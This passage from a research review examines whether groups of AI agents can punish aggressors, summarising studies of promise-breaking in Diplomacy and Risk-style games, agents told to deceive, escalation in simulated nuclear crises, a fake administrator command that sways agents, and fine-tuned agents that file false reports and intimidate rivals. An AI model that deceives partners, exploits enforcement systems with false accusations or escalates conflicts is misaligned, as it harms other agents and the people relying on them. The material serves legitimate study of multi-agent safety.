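where α sets how much the agent cares about punishment. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose that one move gives the victim a 20% chance of winning and the offender 15%, while another gives the victim 18% and the offender 8%. The first move scores 5 and the second 10, so the victim gives up 2 points of its own chance to take 7 from the offender. If every game has one winner, the other five players gain those 9 points between them without doing anything. That is second-order free riding in a severe form.

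Refusing to deal with deviators reduced their advantage but did not always remove it. Active sanctions worked better, and when sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents they had cheated.

This falls short of collective security because each agent punishes only players that broke a contract with it. The conditional deviators made many enemies because they broke contracts whenever they saw even a slight advantage. A deviator that betrayed only one partner would have faced one hostile player and five still willing to deal with it. The punishment also never ends, so an offender has no reason to reform.

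### What deviators learn

A deviator that breaks every contract is easy to deter, so Kramár and colleagues built one that keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate is small enough. From then on, it behaves like a conditional deviator. The researchers tuned both thresholds to give it the best results against six sanctioning agents.

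With peace contracts, the best version kept 99.8% of its contracts. When it broke one, it waited until turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. With contracts that fixed every move, it kept 99.7% and waited until turn 93 of 110 on average. Its win rate was 1.7% higher than a sanctioning agent's with peace contracts and 1.0% higher with contracts that fixed every move. These differences are relative, so in a seven-player game with one winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.25%.

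The threat of sanctions thus made nearly all communication honest, even though the deviator had no inclination to be honest. The remaining breaches show that the threat is weakest near the end of a game, when little time remains for punishment, and against a player that has already weakened its rivals. The deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but this figure overstates the value of betrayal because the deviator chose to betray when it was already in a strong position.

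Sanctioning may also not last, because it hurts an agent's own game more when many players break their contracts, and an agent that can learn may discover that it does better by stopping. Kramár and colleagues found that the sanctioning population was close to an equilibrium but not at one. Bachrach and Kramár suggest that cooperation might last longer if the same players met over many games or could check one another's reputations.

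All these agents punished because their designers had programmed them to. The experiments show what a readiness to punish can achieve, but not whether agents would be ready to punish without such programming.

### Language models at the same board

Meta's Cicero brought language models into Diplomacy in 2022 by combining one with a separate strategic planner. It negotiated with people in ordinary language and played at a human level, but it needed special training on human games.

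Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Democratizing Diplomacy* with a test harness, a program that lets an ordinary language model play the full game. The harness turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and describes the enemies and supply centres near each unit. It also gives each agent a private diary and a record of its relationship with every other power. In the main tests, the model being tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games stopped in the game year 1925.

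To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues analysed eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several candidates, it kept the one it was most confident about. Another copy checked whether France's next orders carried out the promise, counting a failure to act as a breach.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The type of promise mattered more than the model:

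| Model | Non-aggression promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Models differ in how often they break promises partly because they make different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises concerned joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises and broken each type at its own usual rate, the gap between them would have been about a third smaller.

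These agents mostly kept promises to leave others alone but broke most of their promises to act together. That is a problem for collective security, which depends on joint action. If a plan needs support from two allies, and each independently keeps its promise 24% to 34% of the time, both will provide support in only 6% to 12% of cases.

Some of these failures were probably mistakes. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and Duffy and colleagues note that support orders were especially prone to error. A player that retaliated against every missing support order would often punish an ally that had tried to help but had written the order incorrectly. The GPT-4o judge was also fallible. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of it agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

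### When a broken promise is not an offence

Simpler games make it easier to separate harmful breaches from harmless ones, because researchers can calculate who gains from each. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) gave nine models an announced move in a one-off game and let them privately choose a different one. The models did so in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them usually did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters wrote the announcements, so a model may not have seen them as its own promises.

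In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own announcements. Groups of five played six different games for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. After every round, it rated its trust in each of the others, and it saw those ratings before making its next plan. How often a model broke its announcements varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, while Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken promises, agents had usually planned the deception before making their announcements.

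One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Everyone earns 3.00 if all order the cheap meal and 2.00 if all order the expensive one. Groups of five Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises but still earned 2.99 on average, because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. An institution that punished every broken promise would therefore have punished these agents for cooperating.

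Agents can also be honest and still get a poor outcome. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, they began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully, so a reputation system based only on kept promises would have rated them very highly. Their ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, although they were all still earning a third less than they could have.

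A single Llama agent in a group of Claude or GPT-5.2 agents showed the opposite weakness. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, and they exploited it in all ten rounds. It earned 0.02 per round to their 2.62 with four Claude agents, and 0.82 to their 2.37 with four GPT-5.2 agents. Ordering the expensive meal would have raised its own payoff and lowered theirs, so an unwillingness to sacrifice payoff to punish others cannot explain why it did not retaliate. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, whereas the other two models treat them as talk that may mean nothing.

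### Does deceit pay among language models?

If agents punished deceit effectively, an agent that deceived more would win less. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simplified version of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can attack, negotiate in private or place troops on another player's territory to help that player, but no rule enforces their deals.

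O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games with six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 82 of them, one person played against three agents. Agents carried out 70.2% of what they had agreed to do and people 65.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents' private reasoning indicated deception in 20.2% of negotiations. The researchers had no comparable record of what the human players were thinking.

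Agents that kept their agreements were not always honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% of its agreements, more than the average agent, yet it deceived its partner in 31.2% of negotiations. An agent can mislead another about its aims while doing everything it explicitly promised, so checking only for broken agreements would miss this kind of deception.

O'Neill and colleagues then told an agent to use deception when necessary. It behaved as follows against the same kind of opponents:

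| Measure | Standard agent | Agent told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with deception | 21.1% | 83.0% |
| Agreements carried out | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Games won | 22.2% | 32.7% |

The third row is the most informative about punishment. Agents that deceived in most of their negotiations closed deals as often as before, so the other players evidently did not refuse to deal with them. They also won about 50% more games. The study did not measure retaliation directly, but any that occurred was too weak to cancel the benefit of deceiving.

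Strategies other than deceit also helped agents win. Telling agents to bargain harder raised their win rate to 30.9%, and so did telling them to ask for more troops. The standard agents accepted many offers without countering, so the deceivers may have succeeded partly because their opponents conceded easily.

Another experiment roughly indicates the effect of a complete boycott. When the researchers prevented one agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. That loss of about 10 percentage points is nearly as large as the gain from deceit, so in principle the other three players could cancel most of that gain by refusing to talk to a known deceiver. But this agent was cut off from the first turn, whereas a boycott would begin only after somebody discovered the deceit, so it would probably hurt less.

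The rules also make a boycott difficult to organise. Players see only the territories they hold or border and the actions they take or suffer. A victim would have to tell the others about the betrayal, who would have no way to check the story. The agents are therefore not solely responsible for the lack of collective punishment in this game.

### Retaliation and forgiveness

Language models retaliate readily when there are only two players. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered them in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models performed about as well as the best of 240 established strategies. They tended not to defect first, retaliated when provoked, and were generous in resuming cooperation.

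*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports one such exchange in detail. Two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, and each does well if both limit their output. Each firm's profit is its output multiplied by the difference between 15 and the combined output. The experimenters made one firm raise its output from the cooperative level of 3.75 to 5.625. The other, a language model agent, responded by producing 5.0. Its most profitable response would have been about 4.7, so it gave up under 0.5% of its profit to reduce the rival's by about 7%. A round later the rival cut its output to 2.5, and the agent immediately returned to 3.75.

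This agent stopped punishing once the offender had made amends, which the DeepMind agents could not do. But its case was easy, because the offence was visible, the agent lost almost nothing by retaliating, and the offender made a real sacrifice to make up for it.

An apology is a less reliable sign of future cooperation when it comes without compensation. In the two-player games of *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents that spoke of rebuilding trust frequently went on to defect. After gaining at its partner's expense, GPT-5.5 paid compensation in 29 of 30 trials, while Gemini paid in only 8 of 30. Whenever either model paid, both players cooperated. The payments may not have caused the cooperation, since an agent that intends to cooperate may be more willing to pay. Even so, a victim has good reason to wait for payment before forgiving.

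Some models forgive in return for much less. Duffy and colleagues set up a Diplomacy position in which every other power, each controlled by a copy of Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Sincere apologies and lies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. An attempt counted as a success if the power merely stopped listing Turkey as an outright enemy, and a more capable model might have resisted. Still, an alliance is a weak deterrent if each member can be talked round in private.

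People may also respond to apologies in this game. Li and colleagues found that human Diplomacy players who apologised more in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, and could instead arise because players who have just captured somebody's territory have more reason to apologise.

Players can fake forgiveness. In a game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, blue betrayed the yellow player, who pretended to forgive it and later renewed their alliance. Yellow used blue's help to strengthen its position, then betrayed blue and won. Until the last few moves, the group would have seemed to an observer to be repairing its relations.

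### Do the others gang up on a leader?

Joining forces against the strongest player, which international relations scholars call balancing, is different from punishing a promise-breaker. The strongest player may have kept every promise, and a promise-breaker may be too weak to threaten anyone. In a game with one winner, players have a selfish reason to balance, because the others all lose if the strongest player wins. Collective security is more demanding, because members must act against an offender even when it does not threaten them.

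Duffy and colleagues found that relations, which their harness records on a scale from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally), deteriorated as a player grew. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception. The study is inconsistent about whose view worsened. In the main text, the other powers become more hostile to the growing player, which would suggest that they were beginning to balance against it. In the explanation beside the graph, the growing player comes to see everyone else as an enemy, which would suggest that it was losing interest in its allies.

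The two most successful models faced different levels of hostility, but their overall scores for survival and conquest were almost the same. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even when it had a large army, and it scored 41.2. Kimi-K2 was much less popular for its size and scored 40.6. If the other powers were trying to contain Kimi-K2, they failed. A likely reason is that they were weak players, because containment requires joint moves that these models often got wrong.

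Good relations with its allies may also have restrained o3. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation from the game, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 when the players could talk. The researchers suggest that o3 held back from taking its allies' territory. If so, good relations limited o3's expansion more than opponents' hostility limited Kimi-K2's.

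Only one player can win any of these games, so every alliance that gets close to success has to end. This makes lasting cooperation harder than it would be in most real groups, and breaking a promise to an ally on the final turn is good play. Agents that share a computing budget have no such final turn, and all of them can prosper together. A high rate of betrayal in Diplomacy therefore does not reliably predict betrayal on a shared platform. Simulated crises between states are a closer test of balancing, because every side can survive a crisis.

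### Will members stay in a coalition?

A coalition can also fail without betrayal if its members keep changing their minds about whether to belong. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied this with six agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all 2024 models. The agents formed teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. In each round, every agent said whether it wanted to stay in its team or move, and one agent could then move. The researchers called an arrangement stable if no agent preferred to join another team or work alone.

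With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of the trials ended in a stable arrangement. This rose to 58.4% when the prompt asked the agents to reason step by step, and to 73.2% when it asked each agent to compare the skills in both teams, the gaps between them, their likely performance and the effort of coordinating.

Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The specific prompt raised consistency from 64% to 86%. Differences in consistency compound over several decisions, so if a coalition depends on five close decisions, the chance that agents answer all five consistently rises from 11% to 47%.

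These results are weaker evidence that agents are drawn to belonging to a team than they seem. The study's formula for a team's value penalises coordination so heavily that every agent would earn at least 0.51 by working alone and at most 0.20 in any team. An agent maximising its payoff would have left at once. The study therefore measures whether agents hold steady preferences, not whether they recognise a worthwhile coalition. It also assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully, and none of them had an enemy to resist or a partner to betray.

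Steady preferences would still help a defensive alliance, since members like those in the six-member raid example need to predict one another before they commit. Before relying on an alliance, operators could check for steadiness by repeatedly asking each agent whether it would defend another member, then staging an attack to see whether it does.

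## In simulated crises, do agents deter an aggressor or start the war themselves?

A group can fail to keep the peace by ignoring an attack or by starting a fight when nobody has attacked. One cause of such fights is the security dilemma, in which preparing to defend yourself often looks like preparing to attack. A state that buys missiles to protect itself alarms its neighbours, they arm in response, and everyone ends up less safe. If striking first brings an advantage, two states that both want peace may still go to war because each fears the other is about to attack. AI agents could face the same problem. For example, an agent may want the power to cut others off from a shared server only to protect itself, but the others can't be sure of its motive.

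Researchers use simulated crises to see how readily agents escalate, or intensify, a conflict. An alliance needs some escalation to punish an aggressor. Escalation becomes a failure of collective security when it hits an innocent member or goes beyond what is needed to stop the aggressor.

### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the security dilemma to a repeated game in which two agents independently choose each period to attack or do nothing. The game ends when either agent attacks or after ten periods, a limit the agents don't know about. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each agent from best to worst, without giving numbers: attacking while the other does nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

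Four models played 20 games each under four conditions, which makes 80 games per condition. One condition added a third agent, another told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and another let them post public messages. The share of games that ended in war was as follows:

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
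| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The wars in games with a known end fit an argument that reasons backward from the last period. In the tenth and last period, there is no future peace to protect, so both agents should attack. Since war is then certain, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Some agents wrote out this argument in full, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period.

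Under this ranking, an agent may attack out of fear or greed, because its best outcome is to attack a peaceful neighbour. In a pure security dilemma, each side prefers peace to attacking a peaceful neighbour, so only fear can make it attack.

Some invented numbers show how fear works in this game. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3, a period of peace 2, an attack by both agents 1, and being attacked while holding back 0. Suppose also that after each peaceful period there is an even chance of another. Lasting peace is then worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4, which is more than the 3 from a surprise attack. But an agent that holds back gets this only if the other agent also holds back. If the probability of that is P, holding back is worth 4P and attacking is worth 1 + 2P. Attacking is therefore better whenever P is below one half, even for an agent that would prefer lasting peace.

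A third agent makes restraint riskier because both of the others must also hold back. If each holds back with probability 0.7, the chance that both do is 0.49, just low enough to make attacking the better choice. In line with this, the share of agents' private reasoning entries that appealed to precaution or pre-emption rose from 27.9% with two agents to 34.4% with three.

Even so, part of the increase in war is expected because a third agent is one more that might attack. If the agents choose independently, how often a single agent attacks can be calculated from each model's war rate with two agents. A third agent that attacked just as often would raise the overall war rate from 65% to about 71%. Most of the remaining increase comes from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked when it faced one opponent but ended up at war in 6 of 20 games when it faced two.

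When agents could send public messages, the number of wars that began in the first period fell from 51 to 33. Promises can't explain this drop, because agents sent their first message together with their first move and nobody could read it until the second period. Perhaps mentioning a public channel in the prompt was enough to make agents think about trust and reputation. Messages had little opportunity to prevent later wars, since without them only one of the 52 wars began after the first period.

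One GPT-5 agent used the channel to propose a rule that anyone planning an attack should announce it one period in advance, which would remove the advantage of surprise, but the game had no way to enforce it.

The game ends at the first attack, so the attacker keeps its gain, the victim cannot retaliate, and a third agent cannot help the victim. The third agent is therefore a possible attacker but never a possible ally. In the earlier six-member raid example, the number of defenders made deterrence possible. Chupilkin measures how fear and temptation lead to war when punishment is impossible, which provides little evidence about whether a larger group could keep the peace by threatening to punish.

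### When the aggressor is the strongest ally

The closest test of an alliance facing one of its own members concerns a real dispute between two NATO members, the United States and Denmark, over the American push since 2019 to acquire Greenland, an autonomous Danish territory. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) ask why alliances are often better at deterring outsiders than at restraining a member.

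Their theory covers a member that must decide whether to help enforce the norm against coercing an ally, for instance through sanctions or public condemnation. In simplified notation, its payoffs are

enforcing: B + R − K/(n + 1)

staying out: W − S × n/N

where B is the value it places on upholding the norm, R is the satisfaction of helping the victim, K is the total cost of enforcement, and n is the number of other members that enforce. W is the benefit of not confronting the aggressor, S is the greatest possible shame from staying out, and N is the number of members.

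In an alliance of ten with B = 2, R = 1, K = 12, W = 1 and S = 2, a member gets 0 from enforcing and 0.4 from staying out if three others enforce, so it stays out. If four others enforce, it gets 0.6 from enforcing and 0.2 from staying out, so it joins. Each new enforcer reduces the burden on the others and increases the shame of staying out. Above this tipping point, the coalition grows until everyone has joined, and below it, it collapses. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's recent Arctic defence spending, about 42 billion kroner, as an attempt to help others reach the tipping point by moving first.

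This is more hopeful than the raid example, where a fifth member had no reason to join once four had committed. But it depends partly on the assumption that only members that enforce receive B, although a member that stays out would also live under the norm the others preserved. If that member also received B, the tipping point in this example would rise from four other enforcers to eight. The theory therefore leaves out much of the temptation to be a second-order free rider.

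The experiment did not have models play this enforcement game directly. Instead, eight models took turns in six roles: the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. They included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution, applying economic pressure or conceding. Adl and Williams counted four of the eight as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave or weaken an alliance. They report 3,604 completed games and base their main conclusions on the English-language ones:

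| Condition | Share of actions that escalated |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 10.7% |
| Prompt stressing possible American coercion | 28.6% |
| Prompt stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination | 10.9% |
| Russia told to act as a spoiler | 16.1% |
| Russia not told to act as a spoiler | 22.2% |

All eight models escalated more under the coercion prompt, Kimi K2.6 the most and Claude Opus 4.7 the least. Stressing the law made practically no difference compared with the neutral prompt. Adl and Williams conclude that it strongly reduces escalation, but this is true only relative to the coercion prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that talk of coercion makes models escalate than that talk of law restrains them.

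### Aggression or enforcement?

The larger difficulty is that the escalation rate includes economic pressure regardless of who applies it and to whom, even though a member that sanctions the aggressor is, in the theory, enforcing the norm. If Denmark and Canada respond to American threats with sanctions, the rate goes up even though the alliance is working as intended. The jump under the coercion prompt could mean that the American player became more aggressive, that its allies resisted more, or both.

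The most surprising result is ambiguous in the same way. Adl and Williams expected a Russian spoiler to weaken the coalition and increase escalation, but escalation fell by about six percentage points. They suggest that a visible troublemaker led the other players to show restraint and appeal to institutions. The allies may instead have given up on sanctioning the United States, as the theory predicts when a coalition drops below its tipping point. These explanations have opposite implications for collective security, and the pooled rate is consistent with both. A better measure would compare how often the other members acted against the United States when it had applied pressure and when it hadn't.

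The simulation also makes a tipping point hard to see, because a single agent plays NATO. The theory is about many members waiting for one another, but here the alliance acts as a unit from the start. Only Denmark, Canada and NATO are left to coordinate against the United States.

Some of the data are also doubtful. Adl and Williams classified 1,160 of the 3,615 game files in their archive as mock runs, produced by a stand-in program without calling a model. None of the Danish or Chinese games was clearly real, so they rely on the English ones. But their English sample is the same size as the full set of 2,572 English files, so it may include the 317 they classified as mock. The software also recorded a cooperative offer whenever a call to a model failed. The increase from 10.7% to 28.6% is probably too large to come from these problems unless they were concentrated in one condition, but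 the difference between the spoiler conditions is less certain.

The players' names may matter as much as their incentives. Models are trained on a great deal of text about the United States, Denmark and Russia, and an agent playing one of them may imitate that text. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that names alone can change a model's advice. It put different nuclear-armed states into otherwise identical crises, and seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when they were advising North Korea. Different advice for different states can be reasonable, but this sensitivity to names makes the Greenland results a poor guide to how agents would behave on a shared platform, where the aggressor has no well-known history. Rerunning the games with invented names would show how much the real ones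 contributed.

### Joining the defence, joining the aggressor or leaving it to others

When a state becomes threatening, others can respond in several ways. Balancing means building up one's own strength or joining with others to counter the threat. Bandwagoning means siding with the threatening power. Buck-passing means doing nothing in the hope that other states will resist the threat, and is the alliance version of second-order free riding. A state may also seek more power for itself, which scholars call power maximisation.

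Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested which of these responses seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, would recommend. Experts wrote 100 alliance scenarios, each offering balancing and one alternative, and the researchers inserted the names of real countries. All seven models recommended balancing most often to each of the five main countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and India), at similar overall rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more often than the others did, especially to China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Power maximisation was usually the rarest advice, except when Qwen2 72B advised China, the United States or India.

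This result is less encouraging than it looks, because balancing was an option in every scenario and each alternative was available in only about a third of them. A model that answered at random would have recommended balancing half the time and each alternative at most 18% of the time. Balancing also includes building up one's own forces, which a state can do without helping anyone else and which can set off the security dilemma. Finally, the models were only giving advice, and recommending that a state resist a threat is much easier than giving up one's own resources to do it.

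Another 25 scenarios in the benchmark come closer to collective security, because they are about whether a state should enforce an agreement. The main results combine these with 75 scenarios about joining or keeping agreements. Across all 100, every model recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time to each of the five countries. A model that always recommended joining and keeping agreements but hardly ever recommended enforcing them could have scored about the same.

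### Arms races with and without an aggressor

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of escalation by language models, also roughly tests whether agents respond to an aggressor. Eight copies of one model each led an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and averaged the daily totals per nation.

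In the neutral scenario nothing had happened before the first day. In another, one nation had already invaded a second. A group that practised collective security would be calm in the first case and respond firmly in the second. The average scores were nearly the same:

| Model | Neutral scenario | After an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
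| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Escalation varied much more between models than between scenarios, where the differences are within the margins of error. How much these agents escalated therefore depended more on which model was used than on whether there was an aggressor to resist. The score doesn't show whether they aimed their actions at the invader, so it may miss some of their responses to the invasion.

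Nations armed themselves in every scenario, even though they could disarm. Nuclear attacks were rare and came from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, making up about 0.2% of their actions, though a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them far more often. In one case, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a nation because it had acquired nuclear weapons, an extreme case of the security dilemma. Even in the neutral scenario, the prompts gave some nations the goal of changing the world order, so it was not entirely peaceful.

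Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have not clearly overcome the problem. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 crises between two nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. Each turn, a model publicly announced its intentions and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. No model made a concession or withdrew, although some reduced their level of violence.

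More worryingly for deterrence, conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. Threatening an opponent that answers every threat with a bigger one only escalates the conflict. If agents in a group behave like Payne's leaders, a joint commitment to punish could turn a small dispute into a large one.

One reason for caution is that each crisis was a contest with a winner and a loser, so backing down was a way of losing. Another is that behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 looked passive in open-ended games and won none of them, but it won 75% of those with a deadline, where it became willing to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with deadlines.

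In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, a model makes a single decision, without an opponent. Across 76 crises, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of GLM-4.7's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%).

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models answered inconsistently, which would be a serious problem for an alliance. They put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If five allies each asked the same model what to do in the same crisis, they would often receive conflicting advice. Neither the allies nor a potential aggressor could then be sure that the alliance would respond jointly.

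### Punishing too little and escalating too fast

The payoffs partly explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier sanction experiments, where many agents preferred rewarding to punishing. Punishing a free rider leaves the punisher worse off, whereas attacking in Chupilkin's game can bring the attacker its best outcome. A purely self-interested agent would therefore attack but not punish, so self-interest could cause both failures. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the bystanders studied by Liu and colleagues gave up some of their own payoff to punish strangers, with no benefit to themselves.

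The range of available responses also matters, because an agent that can only attack or do nothing cannot issue a warning. In the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force more than half the time when the only alternative was not to use it. When the scenarios also offered a threat of force, it mostly chose the threat. All seven models were also less likely to recommend a major intervention abroad when a smaller one was available. The all-or-nothing penalty in Liu and colleagues' game may likewise have made the bystanders look harsher than they would have if a milder option had been available.

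The roles in the prompts are a third likely influence. The sanctioning experiments place an agent in a group with a shared project, whereas the crisis simulations make it the leader of an armed state among rivals. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to escalate from writing on international relations, which covers how conflicts grow more than how they calm down. They did not test this idea, but it fits the effect of the coercion prompt in the Greenland games. If it is right, the same model might be too timid to punish a free rider in one setting and too aggressive in another.

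Neither failure is clearly less harmful. In the six-member example, the victims of a raid lose 20 in total. If four members mistakenly punish an innocent one, it loses 12 and they together lose 8, for the same total of 20. The damage grows if the innocent member retaliates, and Payne's results suggest that it would. Making agents quicker to punish therefore helps only if they can also reliably recognise an offence.

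A proper test would let the game continue after the first attack. At least three agents would need enough resources to respond and several strengths of response to choose from, and some of the apparent attacks should be accidents. The experimenter could then record whom the agents punished, how severely and for how long. Until such tests exist, an operator could reduce the risk of escalation by giving agents mild responses as well as severe ones, and allowing the severe ones only after the system has logged an actual attack.

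## Can a defector turn the group's power to punish against innocent members?

If a group punishes members based on accusations, any member can harm another by making a false one. Suppose the raider in the six-member example accuses an innocent member before anyone accuses the raider. If the other four members believe the accusation and punish the innocent member, all five end up worse off, while the raider loses nothing. The raider may also escape suspicion, and the four have fewer resources left to punish a real offender. Where members compete, the accuser gains even more, because an expelled rival can no longer win customers.

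The small Qwen models that fined generous contributors had no apparent plan, but a false accuser deliberately gets other members to punish someone innocent.

### Marketers, chatbots and fishers

The fullest study of this problem is *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt (July 2026). They built three 15-round environments. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network. Each round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post, and each agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. In the second, 16 to 64 chatbot services compete in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request. The third is the fishery with a catch limit mentioned earlier, in which up to 20 agents share a lake.

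Each environment has written norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Any agent can report another for breaking them. Under the initial rule, the platform removes every reported agent, and a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the game. The remaining agents learn which agent was removed, but not which one reported it.

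Half of the agents in each game are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. One was to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, on examples of bad advice and insecure code. These examples are unrelated to advertising, fishing or reports, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. For comparison, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code.

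The other bad agents got their character from a prompt. The mildest version tells the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but does not mention reports. A second version hints that the enforcement system could help it eliminate competitors, and a third tells it outright to file reports to eliminate them.

GPT-5-mini judged whether each agent had broken a norm by reading the agent's last three rounds, including its private reasoning. A stronger judge based on GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5-mini's mistakes were usually missed violations. Among the agents it cleared, the stronger judge found violations by 13% in the marketing game, 28% in the chatbot game and 37% in the fishery. Some of the accusations that the study counts as false were therefore probably true.

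### False reports without instructions

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms much more often than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot games, they also filed mostly false reports, although nobody had told them to and their training examples contained no false reports. One marketing agent explained that it was reporting a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". With so many false reports, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in both games.

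Besides reporting others, a few bad agents sent private messages to intimidate competitors or to ask other agents to report a third party, and some in the fishery used the threat of a report as leverage. An enforcement system can help an extortionist even if it never acts on a false report, as long as the victim fears that it might.

Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found the same pattern. Bad agents fine-tuned on 20,000 examples filed more false reports than those fine-tuned on 10,000. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

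### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the same kind of fine-tuned agents mostly reported real offenders, and the platform removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference between the fishery and the marketing setting to incentives. When 16 marketers compete for 64 votes, each gets 4 on average, so removing any one of them, whether or not it broke a norm, raises the others' average to about 4.3.

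In the fishery, the benefit of removing an agent depends on how much it was catching. Under the study's growth formula, the lake regrows by at most 225 fish a round. An agent that catches the maximum of 100 takes nearly half of that, while one that catches 14, an equal share among 16 agents, takes about 6%. Even a selfish agent therefore gains most by reporting agents that overfish.

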